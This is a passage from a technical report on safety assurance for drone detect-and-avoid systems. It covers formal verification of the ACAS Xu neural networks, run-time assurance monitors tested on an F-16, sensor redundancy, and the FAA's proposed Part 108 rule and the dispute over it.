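A developer who combines several kinds of evidence must not count the same fact twice. Suppose a simulation gives the developer 80% prior confidence that the risk ratio (RR) is at most 0.15, and the developer then tests this with nine more encounters in the same simulator. If the simulator overestimates the detector's performance, both results are wrong for the same reason, and the formula's 96% is unreliable. The prior should come from a different source, such as the service record of earlier detectors, checked against what happened in flight.

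The records must also be detailed enough to combine. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log counts failures without recording their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. A detect-and-avoid log should therefore distinguish missed intruders from unnecessary manoeuvres and record the conditions of each encounter, so that an assessor can recalculate the RR for a new mix of traffic.

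## Proving properties of learned avoidance logic and guarding it in flight

Tests only sample a system's behaviour, so they can miss faults. If a network is small enough, a developer can instead prove that its output meets a condition for every input in a stated range. The developer can also add a simple monitor that takes over in flight when the network's command would be unsafe. Both methods suit the logic that chooses a manoeuvre better than the detector that finds the intruder. The best-studied case is a set of networks that replaced a table from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for large drones.

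### Compressing the ACAS Xu table

ACAS X selects manoeuvres from a precomputed table of scores. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) studies an early table for horizontal manoeuvres. Seven variables describe each encounter: the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The table scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and turns to the left or right at 1.5° or 3° per second.

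The full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Removing states where the scores changed smoothly left 120 million states with five scores each, which still needed more than 2 GB. Julian and colleagues wanted the logic to run on avionics already in use, because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. They estimated that anything under 120 MB would fit.

Their first network had about 600,000 parameters and needed only 2.4 MB, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They therefore trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Each has six hidden layers of 45 units and about 11,000 parameters. Only one network runs for each state, so the set is slightly faster than the table.

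The large network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states overall, but more often in states where the table calls for a turn. With ordinary training, the networks reproduced only 72–74% of the turning advisories. Penalising errors more heavily when they could change the best-scoring advisory raised this to 90–94%.

Agreement with the table doesn't measure safety, so Julian and colleagues also simulated 10 million encounters.

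| Logic | Near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per 10 million encounters | Encounters in which the advised turn reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 2.7% |
| First set of 45 networks | 1,846 | 4.8% |
| Final set of 45 networks | 1,451 | 3.1% |

The first set of networks had 25% more NMACs than the table. One cause was a sudden step in the table's scores, which discouraged the system from ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other. Networks represent such steps poorly, and trying to fit this one also distorted other scores. The team removed the step from the training data and added it back to the networks' output with a formula. The final set had 21 fewer NMACs than the table, probably too small a difference to show that it was safer.

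### How a verifier checks a network

A verifier is a program that checks whether a network's output meets a condition for every input in a given range. The condition and the range together are called a property. The verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the range for which the output breaks the condition. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

The ACAS Xu networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A ReLU has two cases, both linear. Once the case of every unit is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula that standard methods can check exactly. However, each network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰, too many for a verifier to try them all.

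A hypothetical two-unit network shows how a verifier reduces the work. Its input x is the intruder's predicted height relative to the drone at closest approach, in hundreds of feet. The drone manoeuvres if the output y is at least 0.5.

- Unit 1 = max(0, x)
- Unit 2 = max(0, −x)
- y = 2 − unit 1 − unit 2

The developer wants to prove that the drone manoeuvres whenever the predicted vertical miss is 100 ft or less, so x runs from −1 to 1.

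**Bounding.** Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at least 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. This bound is below 0.5, so the result is inconclusive. The bound is too loose because it allows both units to equal 1 at once, which no value of x can cause.

**Splitting.** If x is zero or more, unit 2 is zero and y = 2 − x, which is at least 1. If x is zero or less, unit 1 is zero and y = 2 + x, which is also at least 1. Both cases meet the condition, so the property holds for every x in the range.

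If the developer extends the range to 200 ft, the verifier can return x = 1.8, where y is only 0.2. The drone would not manoeuvre for an intruder predicted to pass 180 ft above it. A 180 ft miss is outside the NMAC's vertical limit, so whether this is a fault depends on the requirement.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems, to verify neural networks while splitting units into their two cases as rarely as possible. It lets a unit's input and output disagree temporarily, then repairs the mismatch, and splits the unit only after five repairs. Splitting about 10% of the units often tightened the bounds enough to settle which case applied to each of the others.

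### The ACAS Xu results since 2017

Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on a version of the ACAS Xu networks with 300 units each. Some properties applied to one network and others to many, giving 171 checks. Their verifier proved the property in 130 checks, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. For 42 networks, it proved that the output is never "clear of conflict" in specified situations with the intruder directly ahead. Checking the slowest property on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing.

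Thirty-five of the 36 counterexamples were to a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never score worst when the intruder is distant and much slower. The team judged these violations acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample can therefore reveal a poorly chosen property instead of a fault in the network, and someone who understands the aircraft has to decide which it is.

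Verifiers now handle these networks easily. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. The best tools now mostly use graphics processors to calculate bounds, and split the problem where the bounds are too loose.

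A verifier is also software and can be wrong. In one of the competition's tests, each of the 50 problems contained a hidden counterexample. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found all 50, although its developers had proposed the test. NeuralSAT, another of the three tools that settled every ACAS Xu check, reported false proofs for 12 of the problems, and a tool called CORA did so for 18.

Rounding is a further difficulty because most verifiers and flight computers store numbers to limited precision. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. Guy Katz and colleagues say their checks on rounding error increase confidence but do not guarantee a correct result. An assessor should therefore ask for either agreement between two different tools or a proof that a separate program can check. The assessor should also ask for evidence that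 the flight computer's rounding cannot change the result.

### From one output to a whole encounter

A property of a network's output may not hold for the advisory the aircraft follows, because ACAS X averages the scores over several possible states. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The scores in the table are invented penalties, so the lowest one determines the advisory.

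| Possible state | Turn left | Clear of conflict | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder slightly to the right | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Intruder slightly to the left | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The network satisfies the property "never output clear of conflict" in both states, yet the average selects "clear of conflict". ACAS X also adds penalties to the scores in flight, which a proof about the network alone does not include.

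A correct advisory at every moment doesn't guarantee a safe encounter. A system that alternated between left and right turns each second could satisfy a property requiring it to turn, while the drone followed an almost straight path into the intruder.

Closed-loop reachability calculates every position the two aircraft could reach. It begins with a range of starting states and finds every advisory the network could output for them. It then moves both aircraft forward one step, allowing for every permitted movement of the intruder, and repeats the calculation. If none of the resulting ranges touches the NMAC cylinder, the encounter is safe under the stated assumptions.

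Suppose a drone is 0 to 10 m above an intruder and the network outputs a climb at 6 m/s throughout. The intruder may climb or descend at up to 1 m/s, so the vertical separation grows by 5 to 7 m each second. After seven seconds it is between 35 and 59 m, beyond the NMAC vertical limit of about 30 m. If the aircraft take at least seven seconds to come within the horizontal limit, this proves that no NMAC occurs.

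The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. If the intruder may climb at 3 m/s, the separation after seven seconds could be only 21 m, and the proof fails. If the height reading can be wrong by 5 m, the drone may seem to be below an intruder that is actually below the drone. The network might then output a descent, so the calculation must include that case too.

Another kind of closed-loop proof shows that a quantity, rather like energy, keeps falling as the aircraft moves, so that the aircraft settles into a safe state. This avoids following each step of the motion. Kaulen and colleagues describe one problem set that applies this method to a neural network flying a simulated quadrotor in two dimensions. The winning tool proved the property for 68 of 80 regions and found counterexamples in the other 12.

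The quadrotor study has no intruder, and its six inputs describe only the drone's own motion. A closed-loop proof for detect-and-avoid would need to add a moving intruder, with assumptions about how its pilot might behave, and a real tracker's errors in measuring its position. Both additions make the ranges grow faster. The study also uses a second small network in place of the physics of flight, so its proofs apply to a real quadrotor only as far as that network is accurate. The general warning about rounding applies too.

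### Why proof is harder for an image detector

An engineer can write a property for an avoidance network, such as "if the intruder is close and straight ahead, do not output clear of conflict", but cannot write one for an image-recognition network that covers every image of an aeroplane. Developers instead choose one image and prove that small changes to its pixels do not change the network's output.

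Kaulen and colleagues' report includes such a test on a simplified object detector with images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property requires at least one detection of the same object to remain after any pixel changes up to a set size. The winning tool proved this for 61 of 72 cases. The result covers only slight variations of those images, so it gives no assurance about images of other aeroplanes against other clouds.

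Size also makes verification harder. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. In another competition task, image classifiers had 3,072 inputs and between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, and the winning tool settled only 129 of 200 cases. Images from a drone's camera have far more pixels than the images in that task. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex method to convolutional networks, the type often used for images. Even a faster verifier would still need a property that describes what an aeroplane looks like.

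One partial solution is to join the network to a second one that generates its images. In a test based on aircraft taxiing, the resulting image-based controller has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Five verifiers settled all 60 cases, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other. These proofs cover every image the generator can produce, but two numbers cannot represent all the weather, light and ground markings a real camera would see. For a detect-and-avoid camera, the developer would still need flight data to show that the generated images are realistic.

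### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance, which ASTM's standard F3269 covers for aircraft, limits what an unproven function can do in flight. A simple monitor compares the aircraft's state with a boundary. The learned function controls the flight while the aircraft is safely inside the boundary, and a trusted backup takes over when the aircraft nears it. The developer must prove that the monitor and backup work, which is easier than proving that the learned function never makes a mistake.

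The F-16's ground collision avoidance system works this way, with a human pilot in place of the learned function. It predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Some newer systems blend the two commands instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe one based on control barrier functions. Such a function is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and the controller must stop it from falling below zero. Their system repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now, and records the smallest margin from any limit. It then calculates:

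backup's share of control = e^(−β × margin)

command = (1 − backup's share) × pilot's command + backup's share × backup command

The constant β sets how early the backup intervenes. With β at 0.1 per metre, the backup has a 0.7% share of control when the margin is 50 m, 37% at 10 m and full control at zero. If the model of the aircraft is accurate and the backup stays within the limits, this rule keeps the aircraft inside the safe region whatever the pilot does.

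### The F-16 flights

In September 2024, the team tested the system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with a human pilot on board. The tests set limits on altitude and acceleration, and the aircraft was not allowed to cross a virtual fence. The backup maneuver for the fence was a level 180° turn. In 14 test runs over five flights, the pilot tried to break the limits.

Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 runs, although the measured acceleration briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. This happened because the model oversimplified how the aircraft responds to commands. The model also represented the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. When the pilot kept trying to fly past the altitude limit, control shifted rapidly between the pilot and the backup, which made the aircraft bob up and down.

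These flights show that run-time assurance can work on a fast, full-size aircraft, but the team has left avoiding other aircraft to future work. An altitude limit or a fence has a known, fixed position, so the aircraft can turn away and remain safe. An intruder moves, and if it is faster than the drone and could turn to follow it, no backup manoeuvre is guaranteed to work. The developer would have to assume a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, as in a reachability proof. A backup manoeuvre could also cause an induced collision, for example by turning the drone into the path of a second aircraft.

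### An aircraft that no sensor detected

A monitor needs the intruder's position. If the camera misses an aeroplane, the monitor calculates its margin as though the sky were empty and leaves the learned function in control. A monitor that checks image quality could detect glare and send the drone home, but it still couldn't steer the drone away from an aeroplane the camera has missed.

Intruders that the drone doesn't detect in time set a floor on the risk ratio (RR). Suppose 95% of intruders are within the sensors' view and the detector finds 90% of those in time. Even if the avoidance logic and monitor never fail, the drone can avoid only 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of the near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that would occur without the system, so the RR can't fall below 0.145 without better detection.

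A second sensor can improve detection, but the gain depends on whether it misses the same aircraft as the first:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

Two sensors that each miss 10% of intruders together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but still miss 10% if the second misses every intruder the first does.

In the Canadian flight trials, the camera missed 3% of intruders above the horizon and all of them below it, while the radar missed 26% above and 13% below. The table compares a pair of these cameras with one camera and one radar, assuming that half of a drone's intruders appear above the horizon and half below. The middle column shows the product of the two sensors' overall miss rates, as if their misses were independent. The next column shows the average of two products, one for intruders above the horizon and one for those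 below.

| Sensors | Both miss, assuming independence | Both miss, allowing for background | RR, allowing for background |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | – | 52% (one sensor) | 0.61 |
| Two cameras | 27% | 50% | 0.59 |
| Camera and radar | 10% | 7% | 0.22 |

The RRs rest on the earlier assumptions that 95% of intruders are in view, 90% of manoeuvres succeed and there are two induced NMACs per 100 original ones, and on the further assumption that every detection comes early enough. The second camera barely helps because it is as poor as the first below the horizon. The radar helps more than it would if its misses were independent of the camera's, because it worked well where the camera failed. These figures come from few flights, including only eight radar runs below the horizon. The radar's settings also produced thousands of false detections.

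Different types of sensor can still miss the same aircraft. A small ultralight may cover few pixels and reflect little radar energy, so dividing the results by background alone may not remove all the dependence between misses.

The share of intruders missed also depends on how the software combines the sensors. ACAS X builds a separate track from each source, matches the tracks that belong to the same aircraft and uses the best one, according to Katz and colleagues' 2025 review. An intruder then goes unnoticed only if every sensor misses it. To reduce false alarms, a developer might instead require the camera and radar to agree before the drone manoeuvres. In the example, the drone would then fail to respond to 64% of intruders, more than with the camera alone.

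A developer who claims credit for two sensors should therefore fly both against the same intruders and count how often both miss. Showing with 95% confidence that both miss in fewer than 1% of encounters takes about 300 independent encounters with no joint misses. Multiplying two separately measured miss rates takes far fewer flights, but it assumes that the sensors miss independently, which is what the developer needs to show.

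## Getting approval and learning from service

An authority approves a drone for a particular operation, so the applicant must combine results from simulation, flight trials and proofs into a case for that operation. If the evidence is weak, the authority can limit where and when the drone flies. Records from service can later show whether the assumptions in the case were right, although some of the most important events leave no record.

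### How a case is put together

Suppose an operator wants to deliver parcels below 150 m over a European town. The flight falls in ARC-c, so the operator must provide evidence that the risk ratio (RR) is at most 0.33. The operator might make five claims in its safety case.

| Claim | Evidence | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Local traffic matches the assumed density and mix | Radar and ADS-B recordings, enquiries at airfields | No flights during air shows |
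| The detector finds enough intruders in time | Held-out test encounters, flight trials | Daylight only, sun at least 15° above the horizon |
| The manoeuvre prevents near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and causes few new ones | Simulation of whole encounters | Routes with 30 m clear on every side |
| Equipment failures are rare and seldom hidden | Bench tests, inspections | Land if a camera fails |
| These claims stay true in service | Incident logs | Report every close pass, stop flying if misses exceed a set rate |

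An assessor can test such a case by asking how a claim could be false even if all the evidence for it is true. For example, a detector might pass every trial in summer and then miss white aircraft over snow.

An operating limit can also make up for a weak detector. In the earlier example, a drone with the camera from the Canadian trials had an RR of about 0.61, because half of its intruders appeared below the horizon, where the camera missed them all. If the authority made the drone fly lower, so that 90% of intruders appeared against the sky, the RR would fall to 0.28 and meet the RR limit with the same camera. The operator would then need evidence for the 90%, because a helicopter descending to a hospital could still pass below the drone.

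### What US approvals have relied on

According to AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?*, which summarises the February 2026 GAO report, most operations that the FAA has approved by waiver or exemption use ADS-B reception and add other sensors only where needed. These are often cameras, acoustic sensors or ground radar.

These approvals need not follow F3442, the standard that contains the risk ratios. In its proposal for a separate standard on cooperative traffic, ASTM reports that several operators have won broad FAA approval by methods that "diverge substantially" from F3442. They passed the FAA's safety risk management reviews and met the risk criteria in FAA Order 8040.6A. ASTM adds that they have met all the FAA's operational safety requirements since then, but it doesn't name the operators or give a collision rate. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety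 when dangerous encounters are rare.

Sometimes a limit on where the drone flies replaces detection. Titan Protection and Consulting, a security company in Kansas, has a nationwide waiver to fly up to 50 ft above the ground or the highest object on a property. Its president told Aerospace America that its drones have no detect-and-avoid system and don't conflict with other aircraft, which mostly fly above 400 ft. Helicopters are an exception. The trade association Vertical Aviation International (VAI) reports in *Part 108* that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 ft of structures. Those hours show that helicopters use this kind of airspace, but not how often they come near the properties Titan guards.

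Amazon's camera-equipped MK30 shows how much an outsider can check about a drone with onboard detection. Callari and colleagues' simulation gives risk ratios for each type of intruder, but not as proof of compliance with a standard. Amazon has also told the FAA that its drones have detected and avoided crewed aircraft in service, according to AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking*. Neither account gives the number of aircraft that drones in service failed to detect, which is needed to calculate a detection rate.

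On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane boom in Arizona within minutes of each other, according to comments the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) sent to the FAA. AOPA declined to speculate on the cause but thought the repetition pointed to a systemic problem. The crashes don't affect the RR because a crane is not an intruder. But they suggest that identical drones can fail in the same way at the same place, in which case two flights provide less evidence than two independent tests.

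### What Part 108 would require

Part 108 is the FAA's proposed general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight, which would replace most case-by-case waivers. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months from then to issue the final rule. A White House office has been reviewing the final text since 10 July 2026, according to AVweb. The contents were not public when the FAA submitted the rule, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The final version may differ from the proposal described here.

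The proposal covers flights at or below 400 ft by drones weighing up to 1,320 lb (about 600 kg), according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Every drone would need to detect and avoid cooperative aircraft automatically. Drones would also need to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only if they fly in Class B or C airspace (around busy airports) or over Category 5 areas (the most densely populated).

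The FAA (2025) calls these regulations "performance-based", but its fact sheet gives no maximum RR or tolerable collision rate. Manufacturers would test their aircraft against industry consensus standards, and the FAA would accept an aircraft's airworthiness on that basis. Any collision-risk limit a developer has to meet could therefore come from a standard such as ASTM's F3442, whose limits are under review. That standard covers drones only up to 25 ft across, so the largest aircraft allowed under Part 108 might need a different one.

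This arrangement lets engineers update the requirement without a new federal rule. It also takes the decision about how much risk to tolerate out of public rulemaking. A standards committee sets the level, and the FAA chooses which standards to accept.

### Who gives way to whom

Small drones must now give way to all other aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this for many encounters with crewed aircraft that broadcast neither ADS-B nor a signal from an approved electronic conspicuity device, which is a simpler transmitter. The table combines the exceptions listed in the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) with VAI's description of "shielded areas" near structures.

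| Where a drone meets a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast | Who gives way | Must the drone be able to detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Class B or C airspace | Drone | Yes |
| Over a Category 5 area | Drone | Yes |
| Elsewhere, if the aircraft is using an airport or heliport | Drone | No |
| Within 50 ft of a structure | Crewed aircraft | Requirements relaxed |
| Anywhere else | Crewed aircraft | No |

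In the third row, a drone near a small rural airfield would have to give way to an aeroplane that it might have no means of detecting. The operator could comply only by planning routes that avoid the traffic there.

The change in legal duty would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose a drone just meets ASTM's limit of 0.18 for aircraft that broadcast but cannot detect silent aircraft, which make up 30% of its dangerous encounters. Its overall RR is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.43, about twice the 0.22 of a drone that also meets ASTM's limit for silent aircraft. Giving the crewed pilot the duty to avoid the drone helps only if that pilot can see it. A 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study, cited by AOPA, estimated the chance of seeing a small recreational-type drone at well under 10%. Even if pilots saw 10% of drones and avoided every one they saw, the RR would fall only to 0.40.

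The FAA's reason for requiring wider detection in Class B and C airspace is that low-altitude crewed traffic near airports is most concentrated there. But most aircraft in that airspace must already broadcast their position. The number of dangerous encounters with aircraft that don't broadcast depends on both traffic density and the share of aircraft that are silent. If traffic were ten times as dense near a big airport as over farmland, but only 2% of it was silent compared with 30% over farmland, there would be 1.5 times as many silent aircraft over the farmland in the same volume of air. The real figures could show more silent aircraft in either place. The FAA asked commenters how often aircraft fly below 500 ft in controlled airspace with ADS-B switched off.

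### The dispute over the proposal

The FAA says more than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. An advisory committee had recommended the right-of-way change in the FAA's *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022). AOPA, which took part in the committee and dissented, complains that all of its industry leaders came from the drone community.

AOPA wants right of way to keep depending on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre, and it wants drones to detect all crewed aircraft in all airspace. It points out that at least 17,000 US aircraft have no electrical system to power ADS-B, and that transmitters can fail. It supports portable conspicuity devices as one layer of protection. The proposed devices would transmit only from aircraft to aircraft, so a drone that relied on traffic data from ground stations would not detect an aircraft carrying one. AOPA therefore also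 wants a receiver on every drone. Autonomy Global's *Rulemaking Watch* reports that the airline pilots' union ALPA also objects to moving responsibility for avoidance from drone operators to crewed aircraft.

Drone operators disagree about when detect-and-avoid should be required. Amazon wants it on all Part 108 drones, arguing that conspicuity devices will sometimes fail even when properly installed. Amazon already has cameras for this purpose, so a general requirement might cost it less than it would cost some competitors. Wing opposes the requirement to detect silent aircraft even in Class B and C airspace and in certain densely populated areas. It told the FAA that such mandates "are not supported by evidence" and would add weight, cost and complexity to small drones. Records of how often Wing's drones meet silent aircraft in those places would help settle whether the requirement is justified.

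*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises the use of population density to decide what a drone must detect. The number of people below affects how much harm a falling drone could do, but not how likely the drone is to meet a crop duster. CSIS recommends requiring independent detection wherever a drone has a meaningful chance of meeting crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

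In its February 2026 report, GAO found that the FAA had not identified what it would do, after the 2025 proposal, to move towards two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. It recommended that the FAA assign roles and set milestones for communication and avoidance, without taking a side on right of way. Industry representatives told GAO that ADS-B generally works better than sensors alone, and that combining the two could improve safety but would make drones heavier and more complex.

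### How quickly a service record grows

A drone that flies ten hours a day and has one encounter every four days, an assumed rate, would have seven or eight encounters in a month and about 91 in a year. At the earlier example's rate of 5 unmitigated NMACs per million flight hours, only one encounter in 5,000 would end in an NMAC without the system. The table shows what different fleets would record in a year, assuming independent encounters and a true detection rate of 90%.

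| Drones | Encounters a year | 95% margin on the detection rate | Encounters a year that would be NMACs without the system | Time to collect nine of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | ±6.2 points | 0.02 | 490 years |
| 100 | 9,125 | ±0.6 points | 1.8 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 91,250 | ±0.2 points | 18 | 6 months |

A fleet of 100 can therefore measure its detection rate precisely within a year but still have almost no direct evidence about its RR. Showing that the RR is below 0.30 requires at least nine dangerous encounters, none of them ending in an NMAC. Developers can instead use the measured detection rate to correct the simulation, provided that detection in ordinary encounters resembles detection on a collision course.

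A fleet's encounters are often not independent. If 100 drones serve one region and keep meeting the same 50 aircraft, each aircraft accounts for about 180 of the year's encounters. With a correlation of 0.1 between encounters with the same aircraft, the 9,125 encounters provide as much evidence as about 480 independent ones, and the margin widens to ±2.7 points. Spreading the drones across several regions would give more varied evidence for the same number of flights.

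### What operators record

An incident log is most useful if it shows what the system detected and how it responded. For each alert, a developer needs the time, the positions of both aircraft, the closest distance between them, the sensor data, the manoeuvre, the weather and the software version. ASTM updated its incident-log requirements in the 2025 edition of F3442 and plans to refine them in response to new approvals and regulations.

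Part 108 could produce a less useful record for this purpose. The FAA fact sheet lists flight hours, unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, certain malfunctions and damage above $500 among the items operators would report. It doesn't list avoidance manoeuvres or near collisions, although the list is not exhaustive. Operators would, however, keep records of each flight's time, path and altitudes. If the paths are detailed enough, investigators could later compare them with radar or ADS-B recordings.

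Developers can count false alarms directly from logs of alerts and manoeuvres. For example, a review of the 1,000 alerts a fleet recorded in a year might find that 150 were caused by birds or clouds. Developers can also estimate how many manoeuvres were unnecessary, and how many made the pass closer, by simulating each real encounter with the drone holding its course. This estimate is less certain if the crewed aircraft's pilot also saw the drone and turned.

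### Why a missed intruder may leave no record

If the detector misses an aeroplane, the system creates no track, raises no alert and makes no manoeuvre, so the log looks the same as it would in an empty sky. In a year of 91 encounters, a drone that misses 20% of intruders records about 73 detections and no failures. If a dirty camera lens makes it miss half, it records about 46 detections, which could be mistaken for a year with fewer encounters.

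The crewed aircraft's pilot may not report the event either. AOPA says it knows of many cases in which drones came within feet of crewed aircraft, and that pilots usually didn't see the drone until the last instant. A close pass that the pilot never noticed would be missing from both sides' records.

This imbalance can make a detector worse over time. False alarms appear in the log and delay deliveries, so a developer has good reason to reduce them. If the developer raises the detection threshold to do this, the detector also misses more aircraft, and those misses don't appear in the log.

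The developer needs another source of surveillance to find aircraft the camera missed. For aircraft that transmit ADS-B, the developer can check whether the camera detected each one without help from the broadcast. If the camera detected 5,750 of 6,390 transmitting aircraft, its detection rate for these aircraft was 90%. That rate may not hold for aircraft that don't transmit, which include most gliders and balloons.

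Ground radar can help with these. Suppose that over several months a radar finds 200 silent aircraft near the drones' routes and the cameras find 150, of which 120 appear in both sets. The cameras found 120 of the radar's 200, or 60%. If the two sensors miss aircraft independently, the cameras found 60% of all silent aircraft too, and the total can be estimated:

total = (found by cameras × found by radar) ÷ found by both = (150 × 200) ÷ 120 = 250

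Together the sensors found 230 different aircraft, so both missed about 20 of the estimated 250. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. If small ultralights are hard for both sensors to find, the true total is higher than 250 and the cameras' detection rate is below 60%.

### Retraining the network

A developer who finds a weakness while the system is in service will usually retrain the network, and the evidence for the old version only partly applies to the new one. Retraining doesn't change the camera's field of view, the drone's climb rate or the avoidance rule, but it may change the detection rate, the pattern of misses and the false-alarm rate, so every result that depends on these rates or on the pattern of misses needs checking again.

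The quickest check is to replay recorded encounters through the old and new versions of the network. Suppose that, of 1,000 intruders, both versions find 880, only the new one finds another 40, and only the old one finds another 15. The detection rate has risen from 89.5% to 92%. But suppose 12 of those last 15 are ultralights. If the recordings contain 40 ultralights, of which the old version found 34, and the new version finds none of the other six, the detection rate for ultralights has fallen from 85% to 55%. An operator near an ultralight club should reject the update despite the higher overall rate.

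The recordings must include encounters that the old network missed. If drones save video only when the detector raises an alert, the old network will appear to have found every intruder, and the replay can't show whether the new network finds intruders that the old one missed. Drones should therefore also save video at random times and whenever another sensor shows an aircraft nearby. The developer must keep the test recordings out of the new training data.

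After the replay, the developer repeats the tests on the flight hardware, refits the simulator's detector model, recalculates the RR and flies some encounters. A gradual release can then reveal large errors. Ten drones would have about 75 encounters in a month, which is enough to show a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 70%, but probably not a fall to 87%. This check also needs another source of surveillance to identify the aircraft that the detector missed.

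### Moving to a new region

A drone that enters a new region keeps the same network, but it may meet different aircraft against different backgrounds. Evidence about hardware failures mostly still applies if temperature, vibration and maintenance are similar. The operator has to reassess traffic density, the mix of aircraft and the share that do not broadcast their position, and check whether local conditions fall within the detector's operational design domain.

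Suppose silent aircraft make up 30% of dangerous encounters in the first region and 60% in the second. The overall RR of a drone that just meets ASTM's limits for both kinds of aircraft would rise from 0.22 in the first region to 0.25 in the second. If the drone just meets the limit for broadcasting aircraft but cannot detect silent ones, its overall RR would rise from 0.43 to 0.67. If the backgrounds or types of aircraft are also new, the detection rates behind these ratios may no longer hold, so the operator needs new images and flight trials as well as a new calculation.

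The same questions arise when operators move from waivers to Part 108, which the FAA expects them to do as their existing exemptions expire, according to Aerospace America. Years of flights under a waiver are useful evidence if the operator can show which version of the network was in use, which aircraft the drone encountered and how many of them the network failed to detect. A total of collision-free flight hours doesn't provide this information.
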